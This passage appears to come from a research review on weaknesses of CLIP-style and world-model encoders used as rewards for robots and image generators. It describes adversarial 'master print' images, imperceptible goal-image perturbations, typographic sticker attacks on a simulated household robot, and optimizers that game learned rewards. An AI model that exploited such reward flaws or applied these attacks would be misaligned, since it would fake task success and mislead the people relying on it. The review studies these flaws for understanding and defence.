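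The captions "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" contain the same words in a different order. To choose between them, an encoder must represent which colour belongs to which shape, an ability researchers call binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported that CLIP often behaves like a "bag of words", as if it encoded the items in a scene or sentence but not their relations. A reward with this fault would give a robot about the same score for picking up a red cube beside a blue ball as for picking up a blue cube beside a red ball.

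*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed the result on three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLIP gave the right caption a higher cosine similarity to the image than a caption with the attributes swapped 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They disagreed about the cause, however. A failure to match images with captions could mean that the embeddings lack the binding, or that they contain it in forms that cosine similarity does not match. To separate these explanations, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. Each probe predicted the attribute of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube, from the embedding of a two-object scene. They kept CLIP fixed and tested the probes on scenes with combinations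 of object and attribute absent from the probes' training data.

The probes were right 96%, 99% and 95% of the time on the three datasets when given image embeddings, and at least 99% of the time when given text embeddings. CLIP's text embeddings therefore encode word order, at least in captions as simple as these, and its image embeddings encode which object has which colour. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the problem is the alignment between the two. They support this by showing that a linear transformation of the text embeddings improves the matching without changing either encoder.

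The paper compares the probes with random guessing among eight attributes, or 12%, but that is too easy a standard. A representation that listed the two colours in a scene without saying which object had which would still let a probe guess correctly about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison, with encoders they trained to recognize attributes without assigning them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's image embeddings still score well above that baseline, so the conclusion holds, but the evidence is weaker for captions, where CLIP's 100% compares with 85%.

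This result can hold even though the image embeddings in blind pairs are nearly the same. Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 still differ by 0.32, and a probe can learn to use only the part of the difference that matters, whereas the cosine depends on the whole embedding. The binding result therefore explains a failure of sentence goals, but it does not guarantee that picture goals will work, even though comparing two images avoids the faulty match between image and text. Testing picture goals would require swapping the colours in an image and measuring how far the cosine falls relative to harmless changes.

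Newer embeddings have reduced the problem slightly. *SugarCrepe*, a standard test, pairs each image with its correct caption and a fluent, sensible caption that is slightly wrong. *UniME-V2* (2025) builds its embeddings on a language model that also accepts images, and scores 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points higher on this test than EVA-CLIP-8B, a CLIP-type encoder with 8 billion parameters.

### Reversed, negated and truncated instructions

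Tasks that unfold over time can also confuse encoders, because the right events can happen in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues tested this with the similarity rewards they used to train agents in three games: Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), Montezuma's Revenge, and a navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. They based some rewards on CLIP and others on X-CLIP, a related model trained on captioned videos. They fine-tuned the models on recordings of expert play, which they labeled using the games' internal data.

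They then took recordings that matched their instructions and spoiled the match in four ways:

- They reversed the recording, so that the agent appeared to undo what the instruction asked for.
- They negated the instruction, turning it into "do not do" the task.
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one half from either the recording or the instructions.

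The models still gave these spoiled pairs high scores, whereas a good reward would score them close to recordings with unrelated instructions. Huang and colleagues attribute the first two failures to "state entanglement", in which cosine similarity reflects shared words and appearances instead of the change that the instruction calls for. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence but lead to different states. They call the other two failures "composition insensitivity". In their example, an agent given the safety instruction to turn off a machine and then perform maintenance on it could do the steps in the wrong order and get nearly the same score.

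The four manipulations differ in how serious they are for an optimizer. Reversal matters a great deal in robotics, since a video of a drawer closing contains the same images as a video of it opening. Order matters whenever one step makes the next one safe or possible. Negation matters less, because people seldom train robots with instructions not to do something, but it does show that a word can change the meaning of a sentence without affecting the score. A truncated recording is the hardest to judge. An agent that has completed the first of two instructions has made progress, and a reward meant to guide it should probably give partial credit. The score is wrong only if half of the task earns nearly as much as all of it, or if the agent can keep collecting the reward without starting the second half.

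Training on matched pairs does little to prevent these errors, because few of CLIP's training batches would include a caption alongside its own negation or a copy with its words reordered. Expert recordings have a similar gap, since experts seldom carry out a task's steps backwards.

### How a decodable variable can barely affect distance

World-model planners that use a goal image don't compare images with text, so the mismatch that Koishigarina and colleagues found can't affect them. But they can still have trouble when a probe can easily recover a variable that barely affects the distance between embeddings.

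Hu and colleagues analyse this using metric leverage, their measure of how much one direction in the embedding space contributes to squared distance.

1. Choose perpendicular axes along which the embeddings vary independently in the statistical sense of having no correlation. These are the principal components, and λⱼ is the variance of the embeddings along axis j.
2. Write the squared distance between two embeddings z and z′ as a sum over the axes, Σⱼ (cⱼ − c′ⱼ)², where cⱼ and c′ⱼ are their coordinates.
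3. Average over pairs of embeddings drawn at random. Each coordinate difference has an average of zero and a variance of λⱼ + λⱼ, so axis j contributes 2λⱼ.

An axis with little variance therefore has little leverage, even if a probe can recover the information it carries.

The effect is strong even when the task variables are not especially small. Suppose an embedding has d coordinates, of which k hold the task state at α times the scale of the rest, and the rest are unrelated to the task. From Hu and colleagues' proof, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the task state is

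1 / √( 1 + (d − k) / (α⁴ k) )

When two of 192 coordinates hold an object's position at the same scale as the rest (α = 1), the correlation is only 0.10. Tripling the scale of those two would raise it to 0.68.

LeWorldModel's embeddings have 192 coordinates. Its training includes a term that pushes the embeddings toward a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. But equal spread also gives every direction equal weight in the distance between embeddings, so the training does nothing to favour the few directions that matter to a task. The formula is only a rough model of LeWorldModel, since the other coordinates may also depend on the task state in more complicated ways, but it shows that embeddings can be well spread without the distances between them being useful.

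A variable may also be missing from an embedding altogether. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, explain how this can happen when an encoder and its predictor train together. They describe one feature of a scene, such as the height of a cube, by

sₜ₊₁ = φ sₜ + κ aₜ + εₜ

where aₜ is the robot's action, φ is the share of the feature that carries over to the next step, κ is the effect of the action and εₜ is a change that the predictor cannot foresee. The training loss penalizes unforeseen change, and the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the features responsible for it. The arm's position is easy to predict from the actions. The cube sits still most of the time and moves only on contact, so the actions explain little of its movement. If the embedding has too few dimensions for both, the arm may displace the cube. In a simplified simulation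 with an arm and an object, one training method lost the object in about half of its runs.

Ren and colleagues found that another common method, which holds the prediction target fixed during each update, was better at preserving information about the object. But its embeddings followed jagged paths even when the agent moved smoothly, so the distance between embeddings was a poor guide to distant goals. An encoder can therefore hinder a planner by leaving out the object or by encoding it in a way that makes distances misleading, and a probe will detect only the omission.

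### Correlations between latent distance and task state

Hu and colleagues measured how closely latent distance tracks distance between task states in two world models, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. For each of five simulated tasks, they took more than a million pairs of images that neither model had trained on. They compared the squared distance between the two embeddings with the squared distance between the two simulator states, which are described by values such as the objects' positions and angles. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both distances rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

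| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reacher: bring a two-joint arm to a given pose | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room: move between two rooms | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze: move a ball through a maze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These correlations can be converted into the probability that, of two randomly chosen pairs of images, the pair that is closer in the simulator is also closer in the embedding. If the two distances follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.13 gives a probability of about 54%, barely better than a coin toss, and 0.70 gives about 75%.

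The values are low even though the embeddings contain the relevant information. In the Push-T task, linear probes on LeWorldModel's embeddings accounted for 92% of the variance in the task state on average, compared with 87% for DINO-WM. In the Cube task, they accounted for about 99% of the variance in the cube's position, although the correlation between the distances was zero.

That zero is a correlation with all nine numbers that make up the task state, which Hu and colleagues scaled to count equally. Only three of them give the cube's position, and the task's standard success criterion depends only on the cube. The other six describe the robot's hand, including its rotation and how far its gripper is open. LeWorldModel's embeddings also contain little about the hand's rotation, since the probe for one of its two components did worse than always predicting the average. The zero therefore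 doesn't show that the distance is unrelated to the cube's position. Correlating the distance with that position alone would settle the question.

### Whether saturation explains the low correlation

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, dispute the interpretation of the Push-T result. They took 4,000 Push-T scenes, changed one thing at a time in the simulator and measured how far LeWorldModel's embedding moved. Shifting the block by one pixel moved the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for shifting the agent that pushes the block. In another test, they copied the block's position and angle from one scene into another. This alone reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes, while copying the agent's position reproduced 44%. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the two effects overlap. The block therefore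 has a large effect on latent distance, contrary to what a correlation of 0.13 might suggest.

They attribute the low correlation to saturation. As the block moves away from its starting point, latent distance rises quickly and then levels off. It reaches 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes at 16 pixels and 88% at 32 pixels. The blocks in a typical pair of random scenes are 51 pixels apart, so most pairs are near the ceiling, where moving the blocks farther apart adds almost nothing to the latent distance. These pairs dominate the overall correlation.

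Bhosikar and colleagues checked this by sorting 6.3 million pairs by how close their states were. Over all pairs, the correlation was 0.16, near Hu and colleagues' figure. It was 0.41 among the closest 5% and 0.11 among the other 95%. Among the closest 0.1%, it was 0.57. Restricting a sample to a narrow range normally weakens a correlation, because it leaves less variation to explain. Here the correlation was stronger among the closest pairs, which is good evidence for saturation.

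The leveling off occurs because the embedding follows a winding path as the block moves, while the planner measures the straight line between two points on that path. A small movement of the block shifts the embedding in one direction, but this direction turns as the block moves farther. After 4 pixels, the shift still has a cosine of at least 0.90 with the initial direction, and after 32 pixels the cosine is 0.28. The response to the block's movement is also spread over many directions. Bhosikar and colleagues needed 52 of about 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of it. Metric leverage describes such a path poorly because it assigns a fixed weight to each direction.

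The reply is convincing for movements near the goal in Push-T. A successful plan must bring the block to within about 9 pixels of its target, well inside the range where latent distance still changes as the block moves. But the correlation there is a moderate 0.41. Under the same assumption as before, this means that latent distance ranks two nearby pairs correctly about 64% of the time.

Even if the reply is right, a score that is flat far from the goal gives a planner little help in getting near it. The task doesn't make saturation unavoidable either, since DINO-WM's distances reached a correlation of 0.70 over the whole range. Bhosikar and colleagues analysed this geometry only in Push-T, so their result doesn't explain the zero in the Cube task, which could have a different cause.

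### Precision compared with the tolerance for success

Correlations summarize many pairs, but a robot usually has to meet a definite tolerance, such as the 2 cm allowed for the hand in the cube-stacking task of Hara and Suzuki. (The cube itself had to be within 4 cm of its goal.) The table breaks down their hand-position errors by encoder, measured on 5,000 images held out from training:

| Encoder | Median error |
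|---|---|
| DINOv2, large version | 2.10 cm |
| DINOv2, small version | 3.10 cm |
| LeWorldModel | 3.2 cm |
| V-JEPA 2 | 4.02 cm |

All four exceed the tolerance, so the estimate was off by more than the task allowed for at least half of the images. The large version of DINOv2 came close to the tolerance, but pretraining did not guarantee precision. The pretrained V-JEPA 2 did worse than LeWorldModel, which learned only from recordings of the task.

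Hara and Suzuki chose a 2 cm tolerance over 4 cm because at 4 cm many trials would have counted as successes before the robot moved. With the looser tolerance, three of the four encoders would have passed and V-JEPA 2 would have narrowly failed. The comparison is therefore less informative about encoders in general than about how much precision a given task demands of them.

Linear regression may also underestimate what an embedding contains. It applies the same weights to every scene, which works badly if the relevant direction in the embedding changes as objects move. Bhosikar and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe for Push-T and recovered the block's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings with a median error of 1.2 pixels, against a tolerance of about 9. Their task and object differed from Hara and Suzuki's, so the results don't contradict each other, but a more flexible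 probe is worth trying before concluding that an encoder lacks the necessary precision.

Even a precise readout would not be enough. Hara and Suzuki retrained LeWorldModel so that linear regression could recover the hand's position to within 0.14 cm, but this alone did not raise its success rate at stacking. The probe's error had fallen far below the tolerance, but the training did not require the planner's distance to give the hand more weight, and the cube's position also mattered.

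### From confused scenes to reached scenes

None of these tests shows whether an optimizer will reach the scenes that an encoder confuses. Tong and colleagues' blind pairs are photographs of different animals, objects and places, and no sequence of robot actions leads from one scene in a pair to the other. A dog facing left and a dog facing right may have nearly the same CLIP embedding, but this affects a robot only if the robot can turn an object around and the task depends on which way the object faces.

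How far a false match spreads under KL-penalized training depends on its score and its starting frequency, and a test on fixed images can measure only the score. A reward that ignores order will do no harm if Huang and colleagues' agent never performs two steps in the wrong order, but it could lead the agent to settle on the wrong order if that order is easier.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the model with the better embedding distances did not always give better planning results. In Push-T, DINO-WM's distances had a correlation of 0.70, against 0.13 for LeWorldModel. Yet with the largest search budget, a CEM planner succeeded in 75% of episodes with DINO-WM and 92% with LeWorldModel. DINO-WM's predictions were much less accurate in this task, with a rollout error about eight times as large relative to the spread of its embeddings. The goals were also only 25 steps away, so the planner may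 seldom have relied on the long distances that LeWorldModel represents badly. In Two-Room, where DINO-WM had both the better correlation and the smaller rollout error, the success rate was 100% with DINO-WM and 88% with LeWorldModel.

Fixed images can also make an encoder look safer than it is, because they leave out the unusual scenes that an optimizer may produce. Revealing errors on such scenes would require recordings from the policy or planner itself, at several stages of its search.

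## Images optimized directly against an encoder

An optimizer has the most freedom when it can set every pixel of the image that the encoder scores, because it doesn't have to move a robot or obey physics to produce that image. If it also has access to the encoder's weights, it can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score, then change all the pixels at once to raise it.

### One picture for many captions

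In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single pictures that CLIP would score highly against many unrelated captions. They first used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings as captions. At each step, the search changed the picture to raise its cosine similarity to the lowest-scoring caption.

The search had three versions, each with different limits. The first started from a random picture and could set the pixels freely. The second started from an ordinary picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The third could only use pictures that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can produce, and it used CLIP's scores without access to its weights.

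In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later attacked the same version of CLIP with the same ten captions, starting from a picture of sunflowers. They maximized the average cosine similarity between the image and the captions, while penalizing uneven scores and pixel values outside a chosen range.

| Picture | Cosine with the ten captions |
|---|---|
| The matching painting | 0.27 to 0.33 |
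| One of the other nine paintings | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Optimized, Stable Diffusion's decoder only | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Optimized, changes of up to 15/255 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Optimized, free pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| FoCLIP | about 0.66 on average |

The picture whose pixels the optimizer could change freely scored far higher on every caption than the painting the caption names, though people can't recognize anything in it. Chen and colleagues' picture scored even higher and looked clearer, so a picture can get a very high score without visible noise.

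Freiberger and colleagues repeated the search with 25 ImageNet categories. The free-pixel picture outscored all but one of the 1,250 real validation photographs in those categories (99.92%). It also outscored an average of 87% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted categories, probably because many of those categories are related to the targeted ones. Two newer encoders, BLIP and SigLIP, had the same weakness.

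Images like these rarely occur by accident. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes an image, optimized with 100 random captions, that became the top search result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The most successful ordinary image was the top result for 102 of them.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy. A cosine of 0.3 means the embeddings of a painting and its title are more than 70 degrees apart. An embedding between the two regions would be closer to the title's than the painting's is. Optimizing an image's pixels can produce such an embedding, although ordinary pictures don't.

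Some geometry helps explain how one picture can match many captions. If n captions all have a cosine of c with one another, the vector in the middle of them has a cosine with each of

√( (1 + (n − 1)c) / n )

For ten captions with c = 0.5, this is 0.74. Even if the captions were at right angles to one another, it would be 0.32, about what a painting scores with its own title. The optimizer can therefore succeed by moving the embedding toward the middle of the captions, without putting anything in the picture that matches any of them. With 100 captions and c = 0.5, the figure is still 0.71, which is consistent with Freiberger and colleagues' finding that scores fell only slightly as they added categories.

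It may seem odd that CLIP's training leaves a gap, but the loss only compares the right caption with the others. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between picture i and caption j in every direction except that of the gap, and let g be the width of the gap. Then g² appears in every term of the loss and cancels:

exp(−(dᵢᵢ² + g²)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + g²)/τ) = exp(−dᵢᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/τ)

Closing the gap therefore improves the loss very little. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can preserve it. The two encoders' embeddings start in tight, well-separated clusters. Early training flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. After that, the pull of the matching caption and the push of the others roughly cancel in that direction, so the gap remains.

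Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, emphasized the separate clusters that encoders produce before any training, and found a gap of similar size whether embeddings had 64 or 512 dimensions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in a simulation that removes the previously proposed causes, and attributes it to the contrastive training itself.

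To test whether the gap explains the fooling pictures, Freiberger and colleagues shifted the two sets of embeddings toward each other, halving the distance between their averages. Before the shift, the existing pictures outscored 98% to nearly 100% of real photographs in the targeted categories. Afterward, they outscored only 1% to 3%. But new pictures optimized against the shifted embeddings outscored 39% to 63%. The gap therefore seems to explain a large part of the effect, but not all of it. Testing only the old pictures would have made the shift look like a much better defence than it is.

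Shrinking the modality gap also does not always help. Chowers and colleagues found that it made models more consistent without reducing accuracy, but they tested this with random noise, rounding and reworded captions, which are milder than an optimizer's changes. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines cases where a smaller gap does not improve classification, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that neither the gap's effect nor its remedy is the same across tasks.

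### Small changes to a goal picture

Using an image as the goal avoids the modality gap, but small changes to the image can still distort its embedding. Bhosikar and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on the Push-T task with optimized changes to the goal image of at most 4/255 per pixel, too small for a person to notice. Planning success fell from 87% to 32%, whereas random noise of up to 8/255 left it at 88%.

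The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. The random noise moved the embedding by at most 0.42, while making the block appear somewhere else takes a shift of 7 to 18. An encoder can therefore pass a random-noise test and still be easy to mislead.

The planner still worked, but toward the wrong goal. When Bhosikar and colleagues gave it an unaltered picture of the wrong goal, success at the original task was 18%, not far below the 32% with the altered picture. With changes of up to 8/255, the block ended nearer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes. LeWorldModel has a "surprise" monitor that compares its predictions with what the camera records, but the monitor can't detect an altered goal because the model never predicts the goal image.

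A change of the same size, 4/255, reduced the success rate from 86% to 38% in Two-Room, from 61% to 30% in Reacher and from 70% to 54% in Cube. The smaller drop in Cube doesn't mean that the encoder was more robust, because in 73% of Cube episodes the cube started close enough to its goal that the planner could often succeed without moving it.

An accidental change did similar damage in Reacher. When Bhosikar and colleagues rendered the goal scene again, the checkerboard pattern on the floor shifted slightly. The arm was in the same position, but the embedding moved farther than it did when the arm turned 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). Using the new rendering as the goal cut success from 56% to 27–30%. For ordinary use, this is more worrying than the attack, because a floor can look different without anyone trying to mislead the planner.

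### Written words in place of objects

Some changes that raise a score are easy to see. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced "typographic attacks", in which a model classifies a picture by the writing in it instead of the object. In one example, described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". In another, adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI traced this error to a single unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

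In those cases, people set out to fool the encoder, but in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing result from optimization alone. They trained Stable Diffusion to draw what a prompt asked for. The language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

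The reward there was a comparison of two texts, not a CLIP cosine, and Black and colleagues give the result as an example without reporting how often it happened. But it shows that typographic attacks can arise without an attacker or access to the reward model's weights, since the generator learned only from the reward model's scores.

Later encoders are still vulnerable. *SCAM* (Westerhoff et al., 2025) tested models on photographs with real handwritten labels. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models, as cited in *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026). *SCAM* also found that models with larger language components were less susceptible.

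Researchers have traced much of CLIP's sensitivity to misleading text to certain attention heads, the parallel components that pass information between parts of an image in a vision transformer. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues (2025) suppressed the heads responsible. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found these heads without labelled data and turned their attention away from the image patches. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 46.9% and reduced it on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%. This method would not suit a task in which a robot needs to read a label.

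Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack on a simulated household robot by placing stickers that named the object the robot was supposed to fetch. The attack worked in 40 of 59 episodes, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. A mistake could persist after the sticker was out of view because the robot had stored the false label in its map of the room.

The 68% success rate applies to a narrow set of cases. The standard robot used a detector that this attack doesn't affect, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it overrule the detector's labels. They counted only the episodes, out of 1,199, in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker. The experiment shows that a misread label can lead to a wrong action, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a typical home.

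### Texture without shape

In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021), Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues optimized a 3D scene instead of a flat picture. A program renders the scene from a random camera position, CLIP scores the rendering against a caption, and the optimizer adjusts the scene's colours and densities to raise the cosine similarity. This is more restrictive than setting pixels directly, because one scene has to produce every view.

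The optimizer still reached high scores without making the object. Without further constraints, half-transparent fragments floated near the camera and material filled the whole view. The textures fitted the caption, but the shapes were unrealistic. When the camera stayed within a narrow range of angles, the optimizer tended to make flat shapes like billboards, since the score did not require them to look right from the side. Moving the camera all the way around the scene made the shapes more realistic.

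Other remedies created new loopholes. Jain and colleagues put random backgrounds behind the scene to discourage haze, but the optimizer then filled the scene with opaque material that hid the background. They got coherent objects when they also added a term that rewards transparency.

Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, reduced the false matches by randomly changing the colours, position and perspective of each rendering before CLIP scored it. Using two CLIP models together also helped. But making a score harder to exploit can also make it vary too little to guide the optimizer. With the random changes alone, the optimizer had almost no indication of where to begin and the scene stayed empty, so they had to add a term that encouraged material to collect in the centre.

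These methods did not remove the preference for texture. The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) reports that CLIP guidance still tends to emphasize textures and patterns from the prompt at the expense of consistent geometry. It notes that a later method, Dream3D, starts from a plausible 3D shape instead. *Adversarial Score Distillation* (2023) shows a pair of 3D objects in which the visibly worse one has the higher CLIP score.

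Image generators trained with newer rewards have a related problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator with each of four rewards: HPS (a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences), an object detector, HPS and the detector together, and a language model that judges whether a picture fits its prompt. All four led to defects such as duplicated limbs and distorted objects.

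They then checked the rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one defective and one sound picture for the same prompt. HPS gave the sound picture a higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. This is excessive invariance, since it detected that the objects were present but not that they were malformed. Neither reward did much to steer the generator away from the defects.

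### What carries over to agents

An outside attacker searches for an input that will cause a chosen wrong outcome, while an agent only searches for a high score. The altered goal images and the stickers were attacks, and securing the robot's camera and goal image would prevent some of them. The misspelled numbers and billboard shapes came from optimizers maximizing their own rewards without any tampering, so security measures would not have helped.

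Attacks show that an encoder makes certain errors, but a robot that can't edit pixels may be unable to trigger them. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest that such limits matter, since the optimized pictures scored lower when the search had fewer pictures to choose from. When the search was limited to pictures that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce, the results scored barely higher than the real paintings. That search also lacked the encoder's gradient, so the limit on pictures may not explain the whole difference.

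Agents have many opportunities to search. The humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained to kneel received a CLIP score at each of 10 million steps, whereas Freiberger and colleagues' most restricted search scored about 560,000 pictures. But the humanoid's pictures varied little, because they all showed the same body in the same simulated setting.

Many of the optimized pictures are also fragile. Chen and colleagues found that converting their optimized pictures to greyscale cut the score by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Freiberger and colleagues report that cropping or covering part of a picture also weakens the effect. A real robot would struggle to maintain a precise pattern of colours as the light and camera view changed. This is easier in a simulator, where the same pose can produce exactly the same pixels every time.

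An agent could more plausibly exploit an encoder through words, textures and viewpoints, because these don't depend on exact pixel values. A robot usually can't write, but it could turn a printed label toward the camera. If there is only one fixed camera, the robot could also learn to arrange objects so that they look right only from that side, like the optimizer that made billboards. These are inferences from pictures and 3D scenes, not from the behaviour of agents.

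A planner searching with a world model has more freedom than a robot, because it scores predicted embeddings that need not correspond to any image a camera could take. An action sequence can then be an adversarial example against the world model.

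## Humanoids trained to match a description of a pose

A reinforcement learner in a simulator can change the picture that an encoder scores only by moving a body that obeys physics. This rules out most of the optimized pictures but leaves millions of poses to try. The kneeling humanoid comes from an experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues that tests this case directly. The only reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and a single sentence.

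### Eight poses, one sentence each

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid separately on eight poses. They began every description with "a humanoid robot" and reported results from the first wording they tried for each pose.

| Rest of the sentence | Requirement for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Knees on the floor and outward, feet inward | 100% |
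| "standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor with legs stretched sideways | 100% |
| "standing up with hands on hips" | Hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
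| "standing up on one leg" | One foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |

The researchers trained the humanoid on each pose with four random seeds and saved the policy every 128,000 steps, which gave about 300 policies per pose. They picked the one with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes of that policy and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps.

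Choosing policies by CLIP reward makes the five perfect results more convincing, because choosing this way optimizes further against the score. If any of the 300 policies had found a false match that scored higher than the real pose, it would have been chosen. But all 100 episodes come from one policy, so the success rate doesn't show how many of the four seeds learned the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues call their evaluation very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could judge.

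### Why three poses failed

Rewording the sentences and retuning the training brought no major improvement on the other three poses, and neither did adjusting the score with goal-baseline regularization.

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP can't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing. This seems too strong for hands on hips. The humanoid kept its hands on its hips for most of the time in 64% of episodes, so unless that is a natural resting position for this body, the CLIP score must have depended partly on where the hands were.

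The suggestion is more plausible for crossed arms, but it is untested. The 0% has at least three possible causes:

- Ordinary standing scores higher than crossed arms, so training moved the humanoid away from the goal. This would be exploitation of an error in the encoder.
- The two poses score about the same, so the reward was uninformative and the humanoid had no reason to move its arms.
- Crossed arms score higher, but the policy seldom reached the pose or could not hold it.

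Rocamonde and colleagues do not report the scores that would distinguish these three causes. They write in their blog post, *VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, that the humanoid could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg, but not competently. Since it did reach the crossed-arms pose, training could have reinforced that pose if it had scored clearly higher. That makes the third cause less likely but doesn't help choose between the first two.

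The humanoid may have failed to stand on one leg because of its body. If it topples whenever it lifts a foot, it can't collect the reward for holding the pose, however accurate the score. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) added feet to the standard humanoid so that it could stand stably, which suggests that its round feet were a handicap. But the humanoid in the 2023 experiment learned to stand on two round feet in every episode. Repeating the one-leg task with proper feet would show whether CLIP's score is also at fault.

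So none of the three failures is clear evidence of exploitation. The crossed arms could be exploitation, but an uninformative score would produce the same result.

### Simulated bodies that don't look like photographs

CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, few of which look like the standard humanoid. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel using three versions of the graphics. With the original colours and camera, it succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the body and background raised this to 91%. Also replacing the camera that moved with the humanoid with a fixed one angled slightly downward raised it to 100%.

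The first difference is large enough to take seriously. The second is only nine episodes in a hundred, and another training run might have erased or reversed it. Rocamonde and colleagues did not test the new camera with the old colours, so it is unclear how much the camera would have helped on its own.

The results on their two simpler tasks are consistent with this. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole balanced, CLIP's reward was highest with the pole upright, and the agent learned the task. CartPole normally ends an episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even a meaningless one, would teach the agent to balance the pole. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule so that success would depend on CLIP. MountainCar, as described earlier, was learnable only with realistic textures. Without them, the agent failed because the score was badly shaped, not because of a false match.

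In *GROVE*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of appearance without training a policy. They asked 25 people to rate how well various humanoid poses matched various descriptions, and compared the ratings with CLIP's cosines for pictures of the same poses. They rescaled both so that the best pose for each description scored 1 and the worst scored 0. On their measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, CLIP reached 0.37 with pictures from the simulator and 0.49 with photorealistic renderings. Simpler changes barely helped. Drawing a red circle around the figure gave 0.38, as did rewording the description.

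These numbers can help compare methods but not judge whether 0.49 is good. The measure has no fixed chance level, and two unrelated sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would agree at 0.5. Cui and colleagues used ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, so a larger one might be less sensitive to the graphics.

They also trained policies for a humanoid that had to bow, including one with Rocamonde and colleagues' method. People rated how well it completed the task on a scale from 0 to 10. It scored 1.7 with the original textures and 3.5, still a poor result, with improved ones, so appearance affects bowing as well as kneeling.

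Photorealistic rendering at every training step would be too slow, so Cui and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a realistic picture directly from the humanoid's joint angles. They trained it on about 1.7 million poses, each rendered from five angles. They combined the resulting CLIP-based score with code that a language model wrote to compute rewards, since code can check exact positions and speeds. If the CLIP-based score kept falling during training and ended up very low, the language model wrote new code. With this system, the bowing humanoid scored 6.3 on the original textures.

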